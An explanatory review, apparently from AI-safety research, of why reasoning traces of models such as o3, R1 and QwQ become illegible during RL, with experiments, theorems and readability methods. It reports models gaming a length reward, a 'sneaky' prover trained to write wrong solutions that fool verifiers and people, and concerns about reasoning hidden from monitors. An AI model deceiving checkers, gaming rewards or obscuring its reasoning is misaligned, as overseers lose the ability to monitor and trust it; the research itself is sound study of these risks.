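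Jose and nostalgebraist meant different things by "helping". Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning might be better than no reasoning but worse than a legible version. nostalgebraist agreed, and had only meant that the illegible text did not help compared with legible reasoning. The truncation test compares illegible reasoning with none, whereas the 100 attempts compare it with legible reasoning, so a large loss in the first is consistent with almost no difference in the second.

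### Deleting the odd words and retraining

The commenter who criticised the truncation test suggested a better one, and Biddulph proposed a similar design. Both involve retraining the model so that the edited traces are no longer unfamiliar to it:

1. Collect traces and answers from a model that writes odd text.
2. Have a capable language model delete the odd words, or reword them in plain language, and keep everything that makes sense.
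3. Fine-tune the original model on the edited traces with the original answers.
4. Compare its accuracy before and after.

If the odd words did nothing, the retrained model should learn to be about as accurate without them as it was before. If they carried information, it should remain less accurate. Biddulph also suggested replacing the odd words with dots. A model might be using the words only for the extra round of computation that each additional token provides. Dots would preserve that computation but remove any meaning.

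The commenter was 90% confident that deleting the illegible text and retraining would lower performance by no more than 3% for any of the models Jose had studied, and guessed that careful editing could reduce the loss to under 1%. Jose expected a loss of more than 3% for models whose traces were as illegible as o3's, though a smaller one than his truncation test had shown. He had wanted to run the experiment himself but never did.

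The closest completed experiment is an earlier one by the commenter, which Jose cites. When models were trained on paraphrased reasoning, their performance fell by about 3–4%. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate illegible words, but it suggests roughly how much rewording alone can lower performance. A 3% loss after removing odd text would therefore be hard to interpret unless researchers also reworded an equal amount of ordinary text and compared the two losses.

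The editing step is the weak point, because models may not be able to tell useful words from nonsense. The disagreements between judges support Jose's doubts about this. If an editor deleted a meaningful word such as o3's "watchers", the resulting loss would come from the editor's mistake. An editor that rewrites too freely could add reasoning that the original model never wrote. The test would be easiest on text like ZAYA1-8B's, where removing the stray character is enough for the sentence to make sense.

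### How common and how useful is illegible text?

Google DeepMind's scores and the two reruns through Novita suggest that truly illegible R1 traces are rare on questions like these when the model is properly hosted. The hosting provider is a better explanation for the large difference between Google DeepMind's results and Jose's than Google DeepMind's decision to grade only correct answers, which probably doesn't account for it. In the data Jose shared, 42 of the 60 traces with grades of 7 or more led to incorrect answers, so excluding those answers would have lowered the share of traces with such grades. But about 10% of the responses that were at least partly correct also had them.

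Among open models, QwQ has the strongest evidence of often writing illegible text, because a second researcher reproduced the result. How often it does so is still unclear, because its legibility grades partly reflect coherent Chinese and ordinary backtracking, and nobody in this exchange compared its hosting providers as carefully as R1's. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for OpenAI's models because they lack the necessary traces.

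The evidence that models need their illegible text is even weaker. QwQ clearly benefits from the later part of its traces, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of the odd words, and attempts with more odd words were no more successful. Most likely, much of this text is unnecessary, at least in QwQ. That may not be true of o3, whose odd words sometimes have meanings that a reader can work out.

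## Why does the wording drift during training?

Outcome-based training lets a model change its wording, but that does not explain why the wording changes. Switches between languages are the easiest change to explain. If a model gets more correct answers in one language, or in a mixture, training makes that language or mixture more common, as Li and colleagues saw in one training run. This does not explain why o3 repeats English words such as "disclaim" where they seem to serve no purpose.

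Researchers have proposed several explanations for such text, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Does the model need the odd text? | When should drift be worst? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable training lets random tokens in | No | With high sampling temperatures or numerical errors |
| Training reinforces leftovers that happened to accompany correct answers | Hardly | When long traces cost nothing |
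| Length limits favour shorthand | Yes, when space is short | Under tight limits |
| New wording comes with new skills | Probably | On tasks the starting model can't do |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. Stray characters and clipped notes, for example, may have different causes.

### Random tokens

A model samples each token from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. Suppose that at every step 100,000 of them would be absurd, and each has a probability of one in a billion. Together they have a probability of one in 10,000, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would contain one absurd token on average.

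The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes something like this in the model's traces. Where a stray character appeared, the most likely token was a sensible one, often "the". The three most likely tokens typically held about 70% of the probability, and much of the rest was spread over a long tail of unlikely ones. The text that followed mostly continued as if the stray character were not there. Token predictions were also less certain overall in the affected traces, perhaps because the problems were hard. If so, this mechanism would produce more gibberish on harder questions.

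The developers then tried min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In their worst test checkpoint, this cut the share of responses flagged for gibberish from 19.9% to 0.1%. The stray tokens were probably not part of a code the model had learned, since changing the sampler removed nearly all of them.

Numerical errors can also introduce odd tokens. Developers often use one program to generate attempts quickly and another to compute the updates. Both run the same model, but their arithmetic differs slightly. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens that the generating program gave a probability above 40% and the training program gave about 1%. For the other tokens in the same text, the difference was about a tenth of a percentage point. A single token with the larger gap could make everything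 after it unreliable, and the model's reward then declined.

ZAYA1-8B was especially prone to this problem because it sends each token through one of several subnetworks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetwork it uses. Its developers recorded these choices during generation and reused them in training. They could then train the model at learning rates that had previously been unstable.

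### How an odd token becomes a habit

Random tokens can do lasting harm because GRPO gives every token in a correct trace the same advantage. ZAYA1-8B's developers found that gibberish was likely to reinforce itself by appearing in rewarded traces.

Equal advantages do not produce equal updates, either. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the model samples a token that had probability p, the basic update raises that token's score in proportion to

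advantage × (1 − p)

With an advantage of 1, a "the" with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01, while a stray word with a probability of 0.1% gets a push of 0.999, about 100 times as large. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that this gives unlikely tokens a disproportionate influence on training.

*STAPO* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) traces unstable training to about 0.01% of tokens, rare ones that contribute little to a correct answer but still receive the full reward for it. When the researchers left these tokens out of the updates, average performance on six maths benchmarks was 7.13% higher than with the comparison methods. If the tokens had carried useful reasoning, we would expect ignoring them to hurt performance. However, the researchers aimed to improve accuracy and steady the training, so their result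 doesn't show how much more readable the traces became.

In *When Implausible Tokens Get Reinforced*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce the credit for suspicious tokens rather than removing it, because some unlikely wording may be worth learning. A rare but useful phrase can then build up credit by recurring in correct traces, while the effect of one-off noise fades.

Wrong traces should provide some protection against drift. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so in the long run a word unrelated to correctness is pushed down about as much as up. But a very rare word may appear in only one of thousands of traces. If that trace happens to be correct, the word gets a large push up, and nothing cancels it until the word appears in a wrong trace. Chance alone could therefore make a few odd words more common.

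The small experiments on models distilled from R1, published in January 2026, show how a model can learn to produce odd words that first appear through random sampling. The researchers sampled attempts at a temperature of 1.5, well above the usual 1, and in some runs added a bonus for less predictable text. The models' accuracy on GSM8K held steady or rose, while their traces filled with words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". The models seemed to ignore these words, and the sensible text around them contained all the reasoning needed for the answer. The researchers saw little or no odd text on GSM8K when they used a temperature of 1.3 or left out the bonus.

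They also trained a model at the high temperature on about 64,000 harder problems. The trained model wrote some nonsense even when they sampled from it at the normal temperature, so the sampler was no longer the only cause. Few developers would choose such settings for a real model, because the high temperature also made the final answers worse.

### Where the training signal goes

At most points in a reasoning trace, one next token is far more probable than any other. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) measured the entropy of the model's prediction at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability, and more than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. The most predictable tokens finished a word, a piece of code or a formula. The least predictable included "wait", "however"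 and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning.

The researchers then trained models using updates from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as with normal training, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Training on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

If the useful signal is about where the reasoning goes next, training should do little to change how a model spells words or finishes sentences, which could help keep traces readable. This explanation also fits R1-Zero, where "wait" became much more common during training. After a 14-billion-parameter model was trained for 1,360 steps, about 87% of the most uncertain positions were the same as in the base model.

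If training mainly affects the connecting words, it could also harm legibility, because it may do little to repair the surrounding sentences once something has damaged them. The researchers found that raising the temperature for the predictable tokens alone could make a model write nonsense, so ordinary text depends on the model staying nearly certain about those tokens. Their experiments measured uncertainty and accuracy, not legibility, so they don't settle which effect is stronger in longer training.

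### Vestigial reasoning

Some text may remain in a trace even though it isn't useful. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that training reinforces whatever accompanied a correct answer, whether or not it helped produce that answer, and doesn't later remove the parts that didn't help. He suggests asking why traces of a certain kind correlated with high reward, instead of assuming that every part of a trace is useful.

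Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule. In one version, the rule was to approve anyone with a positive net income. The base model already treated high income as a good sign, so attempts that mentioned income tended to be correct. In another version, the rule was reversed, and attempts that mentioned income tended to be wrong. In general, training made the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it was initially associated with correct decisions, and less often if it was associated with wrong ones. The text therefore changed according to what had earned rewards early on, even though the model could learn to apply the rule without writing it down.

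Arditi also tested this model when it had to answer without reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when the instructions asked only for a recommendation, and was 73.6% under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning. The gain of nearly 8 points from changing the instructions supports Biddulph's view that some of the loss came from the unfamiliar format. The remaining loss of 18 points could have the same cause, but it could also mean that the trace was still contributing to the model's answers.

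The loan traces were readable, so vestigial reasoning cannot fully explain gibberish. It explains why a model would keep useless text, but something else, such as random sampling, must introduce the odd words. Biddulph makes a similar point about o3 in a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*. He argues that writing "disclaim" twice in a row is hardly more efficient than English, and thinks o3's wording changed slowly because nothing in training corrected it. Jose's finding that QwQ's less legible attempts were no more successful fits this account and random noise equally well.

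Someone who looked at o3's traces from before its safety training found them less repetitive, and suspects that safety training caused much of the "disclaim disclaim" style. If so, outcome-based rewards only partly explain the best-known examples of odd text.

A length penalty should reduce leftover text, which uses tokens without increasing the reward. A commenter on Biddulph's post expected a penalty to remove most of it, and Biddulph agreed. But he advises against using one because it could also teach the model to hide more reasoning in fewer words.

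### Pressure on length

Length limits encourage shorthand. Suppose a problem takes 1,100 tokens to solve in full sentences and 900 in clipped notes, and the limit is 1,000. A solution in full sentences is cut off before the answer and gets no reward, while one in notes gets full reward. Training then favours dropping words, even though style is not part of the reward rule. Biddulph suggests this is why an OpenAI programming model left out words such as "the" and "is". It would also explain GPT-5's clipped notes, although OpenAI has not confirmed this.

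This kind of shorthand doesn't necessarily become a code that people can't read. *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that a model may imitate the look of human shorthand instead of finding the most efficient way to write.

The January 2026 experiments tried to create compressed but useful reasoning, and mostly failed. In one set-up, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 had a token budget for each maths problem, and the researchers usually calculated the reward as

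reward = correctness − 0.002 × distance from the budget in tokens

If the budget is 50 tokens, a correct answer of 300 tokens earns a reward of 0.5. A correct answer of 550 tokens earns nothing, and neither does a wrong answer of exactly 50 tokens. After about 30,000 problems with this budget, the model had mostly stopped doing useful calculations and instead adjusted its answers to be exactly 50 tokens long.

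Lowering the budget gradually worked a little better. The model's answers shrank to about 180 tokens on average, but its accuracy at maths fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The answers were sometimes incoherent but generally legible, and the model did not develop a denser language. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might develop one.

A commenter on these experiments did get gibberish with a length rule, but for nearly the opposite reason. They were training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to forecast events, and its traces kept getting shorter because the task was too hard for reasoning to help. To stop this, they penalised traces outside a set length range.

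| Range without a penalty | What the traces looked like |
|---|---|
| 600 ± 400 tokens | Normal |
| 1,000 ± 200 tokens | Strange |
| Around 1,600 tokens, the original average | Complete gibberish |

One trace, about whether Nintendo would announce a console before Sony released one, includes "again a wait but if PS5 Pro could be pushed beyond market seasonality". The most likely explanation is that the model had nothing useful left to add but still had to fill the space, and could pad the trace with fluent nonsense without affecting its answer. The report is informal, the commenter had deleted the logs, and the first two ranges differ in width as well as length. Still, it suggests that a length rule can push a model towards gibberish by making its traces too long as well as too short.

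### Sullivan and Koller's three theorems

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller published the first formal proofs about how far wording can drift. They treat a model as a probability distribution over pairs of traces and answers, and compare it with an imagined distribution of what people would write for the same prompt. A model's language drift is

drift = average over prompts of KL(human distribution ‖ model's distribution)

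Here KL is the sum, over every possible trace and answer, of P(human) × ln(P(human) / P(model)). It is large when a model gives almost no probability to text that people would write. Sullivan and Koller compare this to forgetting how to produce human language. Nobody can calculate the human distribution, but the proofs only require that it exists.

Under this definition, a model's reasoning can drift and still be legible. For example, a model that solved every pen problem with the same sentence in perfect English would be easy to read, but it would have a high drift score because it no longer used the many other explanations people might give.

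According to Theorem 1, drift under RLVR has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human-like trace possible and then the correct answer. In the pens example, it might write "marinade marinade marinade" followed by 8. As this model's share in a mixture with the starting model increases, the reward never falls, because the answers are at least as good as before, but the probability of normal English traces shrinks towards zero. The KL divergence can therefore grow without limit.

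The proof shows that such a model is possible, not that training would produce it. It also assumes that a model can answer correctly whatever it writes. On hard problems, a real model needs its trace as working memory, so writing "marinade marinade marinade" would usually lead to a wrong answer.

In the January 2026 paper, researchers tested something close to this by rewarding models for moving away from the reference model. Many of these models solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of junk tokens, such as repeated punctuation. At a low sampling temperature, they often stayed fully legible. Even a direct reward for drifting did not damage the reasoning itself, at least in small models.

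Drift under supervised fine-tuning does have an upper limit (**Theorem 2**). The theorem covers only runs where the model's error on its training examples never rises above its starting value. Because this training scores the whole text, including the trace, the error would rise above that value if the model gave almost no probability to traces like those in the examples. The proof also assumes that the source of the examples gives some probability to every possible text. The limit can be very high, especially if the examples are far from normal language. Sullivan and Koller note that a fine-tuned model could drift more than one trained with RLVR on the same task.

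### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The most worrying result is Theorem 3, that whatever limit developers set on drift, some model that exceeds it can earn a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot restrict drift without also restricting how well a model can do.

To illustrate the theorem, suppose people split evenly between a correct and an incorrect answer to a question. A model writes exactly the same traces as people do, but is more confident in the correct answer.

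| Probability of the correct answer | KL divergence from people (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1.61 |
| 99.99% | 3.91 |
| 100% | Infinite |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) When the model's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.99%, its reward rises by less than 0.01 but its drift more than doubles, even though every trace is still as readable as before. The theorem is true partly because it counts as drift when the model stops giving wrong answers that people would give.

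Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They agree that all the drift could be in the answers, but argue that the meaning of the traces would then have changed. On a problem that people mostly get wrong, human-like traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model writes those traces and then gives correct answers, the traces no longer mean what they would if a person had written them. For example, a trace that ends "so twelve pens cost $24" would have to be followed by the correct answer, 8.

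This reply is fair if the model keeps writing the wrong traces, but the model could also write the right ones more often. Suppose half of all people solve the pen problem with a clear, correct explanation and the other half make a clear mistake. A model that gives the correct explanation 99.99% of the time has the same drift of 3.91 nats, yet every correct trace is one that a person might have written and can be read literally. This model would lose reward under a limit on drift but not under a limit on illegibility.

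The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and expect that some tasks need very little drift for a good score. They cite DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, which slightly lowered R1's performance, as consistent with the theorem. But they say in a footnote that language mixing may not count as drift under their definition, since bilingual people mix languages too. DeepSeek's result is therefore weak support for the theorem.

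### New skills and new wording

RLVR allows drift but doesn't require much of it, so Sullivan and Koller looked for what causes it in practice. They think it depends on how new the task is to the model. If a model can already solve a problem some of the time, training only has to make its good attempts more common, and the wording can stay as it was. They call this behaviour sharpening. If the model has to discover a new way to solve the problem, it may also start to write differently.

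They tested this on base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each one on GSM8K with RLVR and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in total. They measured legibility with their answer-guessing test, using three other small models as readers and ten cut-off points in each trace.

| | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) |
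|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility of RLVR traces minus fine-tuned traces | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Each legibility figure is the sum of the differences across all cut-off points, and a negative figure means the RLVR traces were less legible. Llama's and Gemma's RLVR traces were harder to follow, even when the researchers chose checkpoints with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

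Qwen also had the least to learn. Before training, all three models tended to answer the question and then continue with invented ones. The official score counted only the last answer. Qwen scored 20%, but its first answer was correct in another 41% of cases. About two-thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems at all.

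The drift was mild, with nothing resembling GPT-5's "Ear illusions." In one question, a $100 grooming session is discounted by 30%. The RLVR-trained Llama writes "The cost of the dog is $100", then correctly calculates that the grooming costs $70. It confuses the dog with the service, but a reader can see what happened. In another trace, Gemma writes that Lily has 100 friends instead of the 50 given in the question, but still reaches the correct total of 120.

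These results fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with fine-tuning, not with the model before training. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy clear worked solutions, so it may have made Llama and Gemma easier to follow, even if RLVR didn't make them harder to follow. The link with new skills also rests on three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in size and pretraining as well as in how much it had to learn. A better test would be to train one model on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks and measure its legibility before and after.

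### Does each run drift in its own way?

Sullivan and Koller also replaced the outside readers with sibling models. For example, they gave an RLVR-trained Llama's traces to the Llama models from the other four RLVR runs. If all the runs had developed the same new style, the siblings should have read it easily.

RLVR-trained siblings understood each other less well than fine-tuned siblings did for Llama (a difference of −0.17) and Gemma (−0.09), but better for Qwen (+0.56). Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run drifted in its own direction, and warn that a model may not be able to monitor the reasoning of another model trained on the same data.

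At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The fine-tuned siblings had all copied the same set of solutions, so they shared a style from the start, while the RLVR runs had no common text to copy. The RLVR runs could therefore be less predictable to one another even if none of them had developed an unusual way of writing. The January 2026 experiments also suggest that odd wording is not specific to each run, since the same odd words appeared in several runs with different seeds. Those runs used a different model and a very high temperature, so both findings could be right.

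The models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment used their traces, whatever the traces looked like. When the researchers swapped a trace for one of similar length from another question, the model became much less likely to give its original answer, so the traces were probably not entirely vestigial.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Sullivan and Koller acknowledge. They used one dataset of grade-school problems and models far smaller than o3 or GPT-5. The readers were also small language models, which may have drifted themselves. The researchers have not yet tested Theorem 3 in practice, but they plan to do so and to add more datasets.

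### How a habit spreads

A word that becomes common in one kind of task can spread to others. In the clearest example, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their answers in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose. A reward meant to encourage this playful style had also favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

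ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of its responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, though, goblins and gremlins became more common at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only when those instructions were present. Some of the text that mentioned these creatures then ended up in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, which could strengthen the tendency. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

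Unlike o3's "watchers" and "illusions", the goblins appeared in answers, and a reward directly favoured them. They can't explain where odd words in reasoning traces come from, but they show that a verbal habit can spread well beyond the tasks that rewarded it. A phrase that a model learns on hard maths problems could therefore later appear when it is planning a web page.

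## How do developers make reasoning readable, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Developers can change a model's wording by choosing the examples it imitates before reinforcement learning, adding an extra reward during it, or selecting which of the model's traces to train on afterwards. DeepSeek used all three methods to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, but it reports a separate test only for the language-consistency reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the other two reduced accuracy.

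### Collecting and rewriting example traces

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on readable example traces, called cold-start data, before any reinforcement learning. Much of the raw material for these traces came from R1-Zero. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the developers gathered thousands of varied questions and sampled several R1-Zero traces for each. They kept a trace only if its final answer was correct and it passed automatic checks for repetition and mixed languages.

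Human annotators then rewrote some of the traces as natural, conversational prose, a language model imitated those edits on further traces, and people checked the results. The developers also had DeepSeek-V3 tidy the formatting and translate each trace into the language of its question, so some language mixing had evidently got past the filter. The mixed-language pen trace, "12 pens 三支一包, 4 包, times 2, so 8 ok", might have become "I need twelve pens and they come in threes, so that's four packs. At $2 each, I'll pay $8."

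DeepSeek describes its motive for making the reasoning readable as "primarily product-driven". It also concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential that human ways of thinking would limit. Creating the fine-tuning data for R1 took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $10,000. Training R1 took 41,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the annotators' time.

### Adding a reward for one language

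The first round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and the right format, as for R1-Zero, but it also included a language-consistency reward. *DeepSeek-R1* defines it as

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

If 170 of a trace's 200 words are in the target language, the reward is 170 / 200 = 0.85. DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward and mentions no weight that would scale it down. A correct maths answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so, leaving aside the format reward, the totals would be:

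| Trace | Accuracy | Language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all in the target language | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Correct, 85% in the target language | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Correct, all in another language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, all in the target language | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A correct answer in the wrong language would therefore receive no more reward than a wrong answer in the right language. In the cross-lingual collapse experiments, the language reward had half this weight.

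GRPO can make the language reward matter even more, because that reward determines the whole update on problems that the model always solves. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in all four of its attempts, two of them written entirely in the target language and two written 85% in it. The rewards are 2, 2, 1.85 and 1.85, with a mean of 1.925 and a standard deviation of 0.075. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same values that separated right from wrong answers in the original pen example. Without the language reward, all four attempts would have scored the same and the model would have learned nothing from them.

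Like the target word ratio, the formula only counts words by language, so a Chinese trace would score lower for using the precise English word "undefined".

### What the language reward cost

DeepSeek tested the reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the smaller model whose language consistency had declined without it. Consistency stayed stable in a matching run of about 5,000 steps with the reward. The two runs had comparable accuracy on AIME problems, but the run with the reward was slightly less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

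The comparison is fair because the reward was the only stated difference between the runs. But DeepSeek published the results only as curves, without exact figures for the gap or any mention of repeated runs, so a small difference in coding could be due to chance. The axis for language consistency starts at about 86%, which suggests that drift was mild even without the reward. DeepSeek doesn't report testing the reward's effect on the full R1 model, though accounts of R1 sometimes say that it lowered the model's performance.

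Making reasoning readable can reduce accuracy much more in a model's weaker languages. Llama 3.2, for example, lost 8.4 points on Ukrainian maths problems. R1's training questions were only in Chinese and English, its base model's strongest languages.

### Selecting traces and training again

DeepSeek next used rejection sampling. The model from the first round of reinforcement learning generated several answers to each question, and the developers kept only correct answers with readable traces. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added 200,000 others, such as writing tasks and factual questions. When they generated traces for these other tasks, they asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting.

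They then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this collection instead of continuing to train the model that had produced it. This probably helped readability, because any odd patterns the earlier model had learned from reinforcement learning could reach the new one only through text that had passed the filter.

A final round of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, kept the language reward and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit its influence on the reasoning, but the safety model scored the trace as well. DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at this stage. Mistral also found that high temperatures made text incoherent when training *Magistral*, and settled on 1 because lower values gave too little variety. Both choices fit the explanation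 that random sampling introduces some of the odd wording.

DeepSeek published scores for each stage of the process:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| R1-Dev1 | Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
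| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

After cold-start fine-tuning, R1-Dev1 scored 18.9 points lower on AIME than R1-Zero. The comparison is uneven, because R1-Zero had completed 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while R1-Dev1 had only been trained to imitate a few thousand examples. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the cold-start dataset, not to the style of the traces.

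R1 also scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8 to R1-Zero's 88.1. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores, but the gap may also reflect R1-Zero's longer training on reasoning tasks alone, or the longer traces it could write. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200, and its accuracy jumped, while R1's first round of reinforcement learning kept the lower limit. The comparison also doesn't give a single figure for the effect of readability, because R1 did better on programming and far better at following instructions.

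### Mistral's smaller bonus

The French AI company Mistral wanted its Magistral models, released in June 2025, to reason in the user's language. In early experiments without a language constraint, outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral considered the mixing undesirable for users.

Mistral translated 10% of its English training problems into six other languages. A program identified the language of the problem, the trace and the answer, ignoring formulas and code. If all three matched, the model earned a bonus of 0.1. The correct format earned another 0.1 and a correct answer 0.9, so a correct response earned 1.1 with the language bonus and 1.0 without it. A wrong answer in the right language and format earned 0.2. Mistral therefore gave language far less weight relative to correctness than DeepSeek apparently did. It also normalised advantages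 over many questions, so a 0.1 difference between otherwise equal answers was not scaled up to a full-sized advantage.

A classifier that assigns one language to a whole trace will probably overlook a few foreign words, which makes the bonus more tolerant of useful borrowings but less able to prevent light mixing. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a stricter rule that subtracts 1 unless both the trace and the answer are in the language of the question. To protect accuracy, the paper adds a second reward for reasoning that agrees with an English trace on the same problem.

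Mistral says its language bonus kept language mixing to a minimum while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks. This claim is hard to check because Mistral did not publish a run without the bonus. On translations of AIME 2024, Magistral Medium scored between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish), compared with 73.6% in English. Mistral suggests that making the model reason in the user's language may have caused the gap. But the model Mistral started from had a similar gap, so much of it probably existed before the bonus was applied.

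Magistral Medium was trained without cold-start data. Its reward and instructions were apparently enough to keep its language consistent, although training began from a model that could already follow instructions.

### Readable examples, KL penalties and summaries

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, a survey of published training recipes, found that most developers of open models fine-tune on selected traces before reinforcement learning. The Qwen team, for example, removed traces from Qwen3's data if they relied on guesswork, contradicted their own answers or were incomprehensible. Qwen3 still had the lowest legibility score of the five models that Google DeepMind graded, so fine-tuning on selected traces doesn't guarantee readable traces after reinforcement learning.

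Fine-tuning first can also improve accuracy. Mistral trained its 24-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning alone and, separately, with fine-tuning on Magistral Medium's traces followed by reinforcement learning. Adding fine-tuning raised the score on AIME 2024 from 65.8% to 70.7% and on LiveCodeBench from 46.4% to 55.8%, but lowered it on GPQA by 0.6 points. This contrasts with the drop in R1-Dev1's scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of readability either, because the traces came from a stronger model and taught the smaller one how to solve problems as well as how to write about them.

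There is less evidence on KL penalties. A penalty made the captioning model in Lazaridou and colleagues' picture game easier for people to understand, but Mistral trained Magistral without one and DeepSeek used a very weak one for R1. Neither company reports how a stronger penalty would have affected readability, and Sullivan and Koller's third theorem does not quantify the resulting loss in reward.

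Developers can also leave the trace alone and give users a separate summary. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 turn the cold-start traces into clear solutions without adding any new steps, then used those solutions as examples for R1's final answers. Mistral tells Magistral to think as casually and for as long as it wants, then write a short summary containing all the critical steps. A summary written after the reasoning can't disrupt it, so this method should lose little or no accuracy, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to read the trace itself. Blocking or forcing a language while the model writes is also limited, because it changes the trace without teaching the model to reason any better in the required language.

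### Training solutions that a small model can check

These methods reward or imitate features that usually make text readable. Another approach rewards a model when a reader can use what it writes.

OpenAI researchers tried to make model outputs more readable before the company released its first reasoning model. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small "verifier" models to predict whether a solution was correct, and larger "prover" models to write solutions in two roles. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, while a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct. The researchers repeated these steps so that the verifiers could learn from the sneaky prover's solutions.

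For the pen problem, a helpful solution might calculate that twelve pens make four packs, then multiply by $2. A sneaky one might give the price of each pen as $2 and calculate $24 without mentioning packs. A verifier trained on many such solutions should learn to check for the step from pens to packs, and training would then reward the helpful prover for including it.

As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. This is encouraging because the reward came from small models rather than people. However, people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced text that misled them more often.

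The helpful prover solved more problems correctly as training progressed, but a model trained only for correct answers might have improved more, so training for checkability may still have limited accuracy. The solutions were also meant for a reader to check, unlike the private working of later reasoning models, so the results may not carry over to traces thousands of tokens long.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

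Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for making the model's output easier for the model itself to predict. Their method needs no outside monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor looks for.

The method samples several traces and outputs for the same question. For each pair, it calculates

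reward = [ln P(output after its own trace) − ln(average P(output after each trace in the group))] / output length

Suppose a model writes two traces for the pen problem, one that works out $8 and one that mistakenly reaches $24. The output "8" has a probability of 90% after the first trace and 10% after the second, for an average of 50%. If the output is one token long, the first trace gets a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If both traces were vague and "8" had a probability of 50% after either, the reward would be ln(0.5 / 0.5), which is zero.

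Averaged over many samples, this reward estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which is how much the trace reveals about the output beyond what the question does. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), which shares several authors, combined a similar reward with rewards for the task and for a monitor's verdict, while the new method uses it as the main training signal. The new method also caps the reward at the 75th percentile within each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces.

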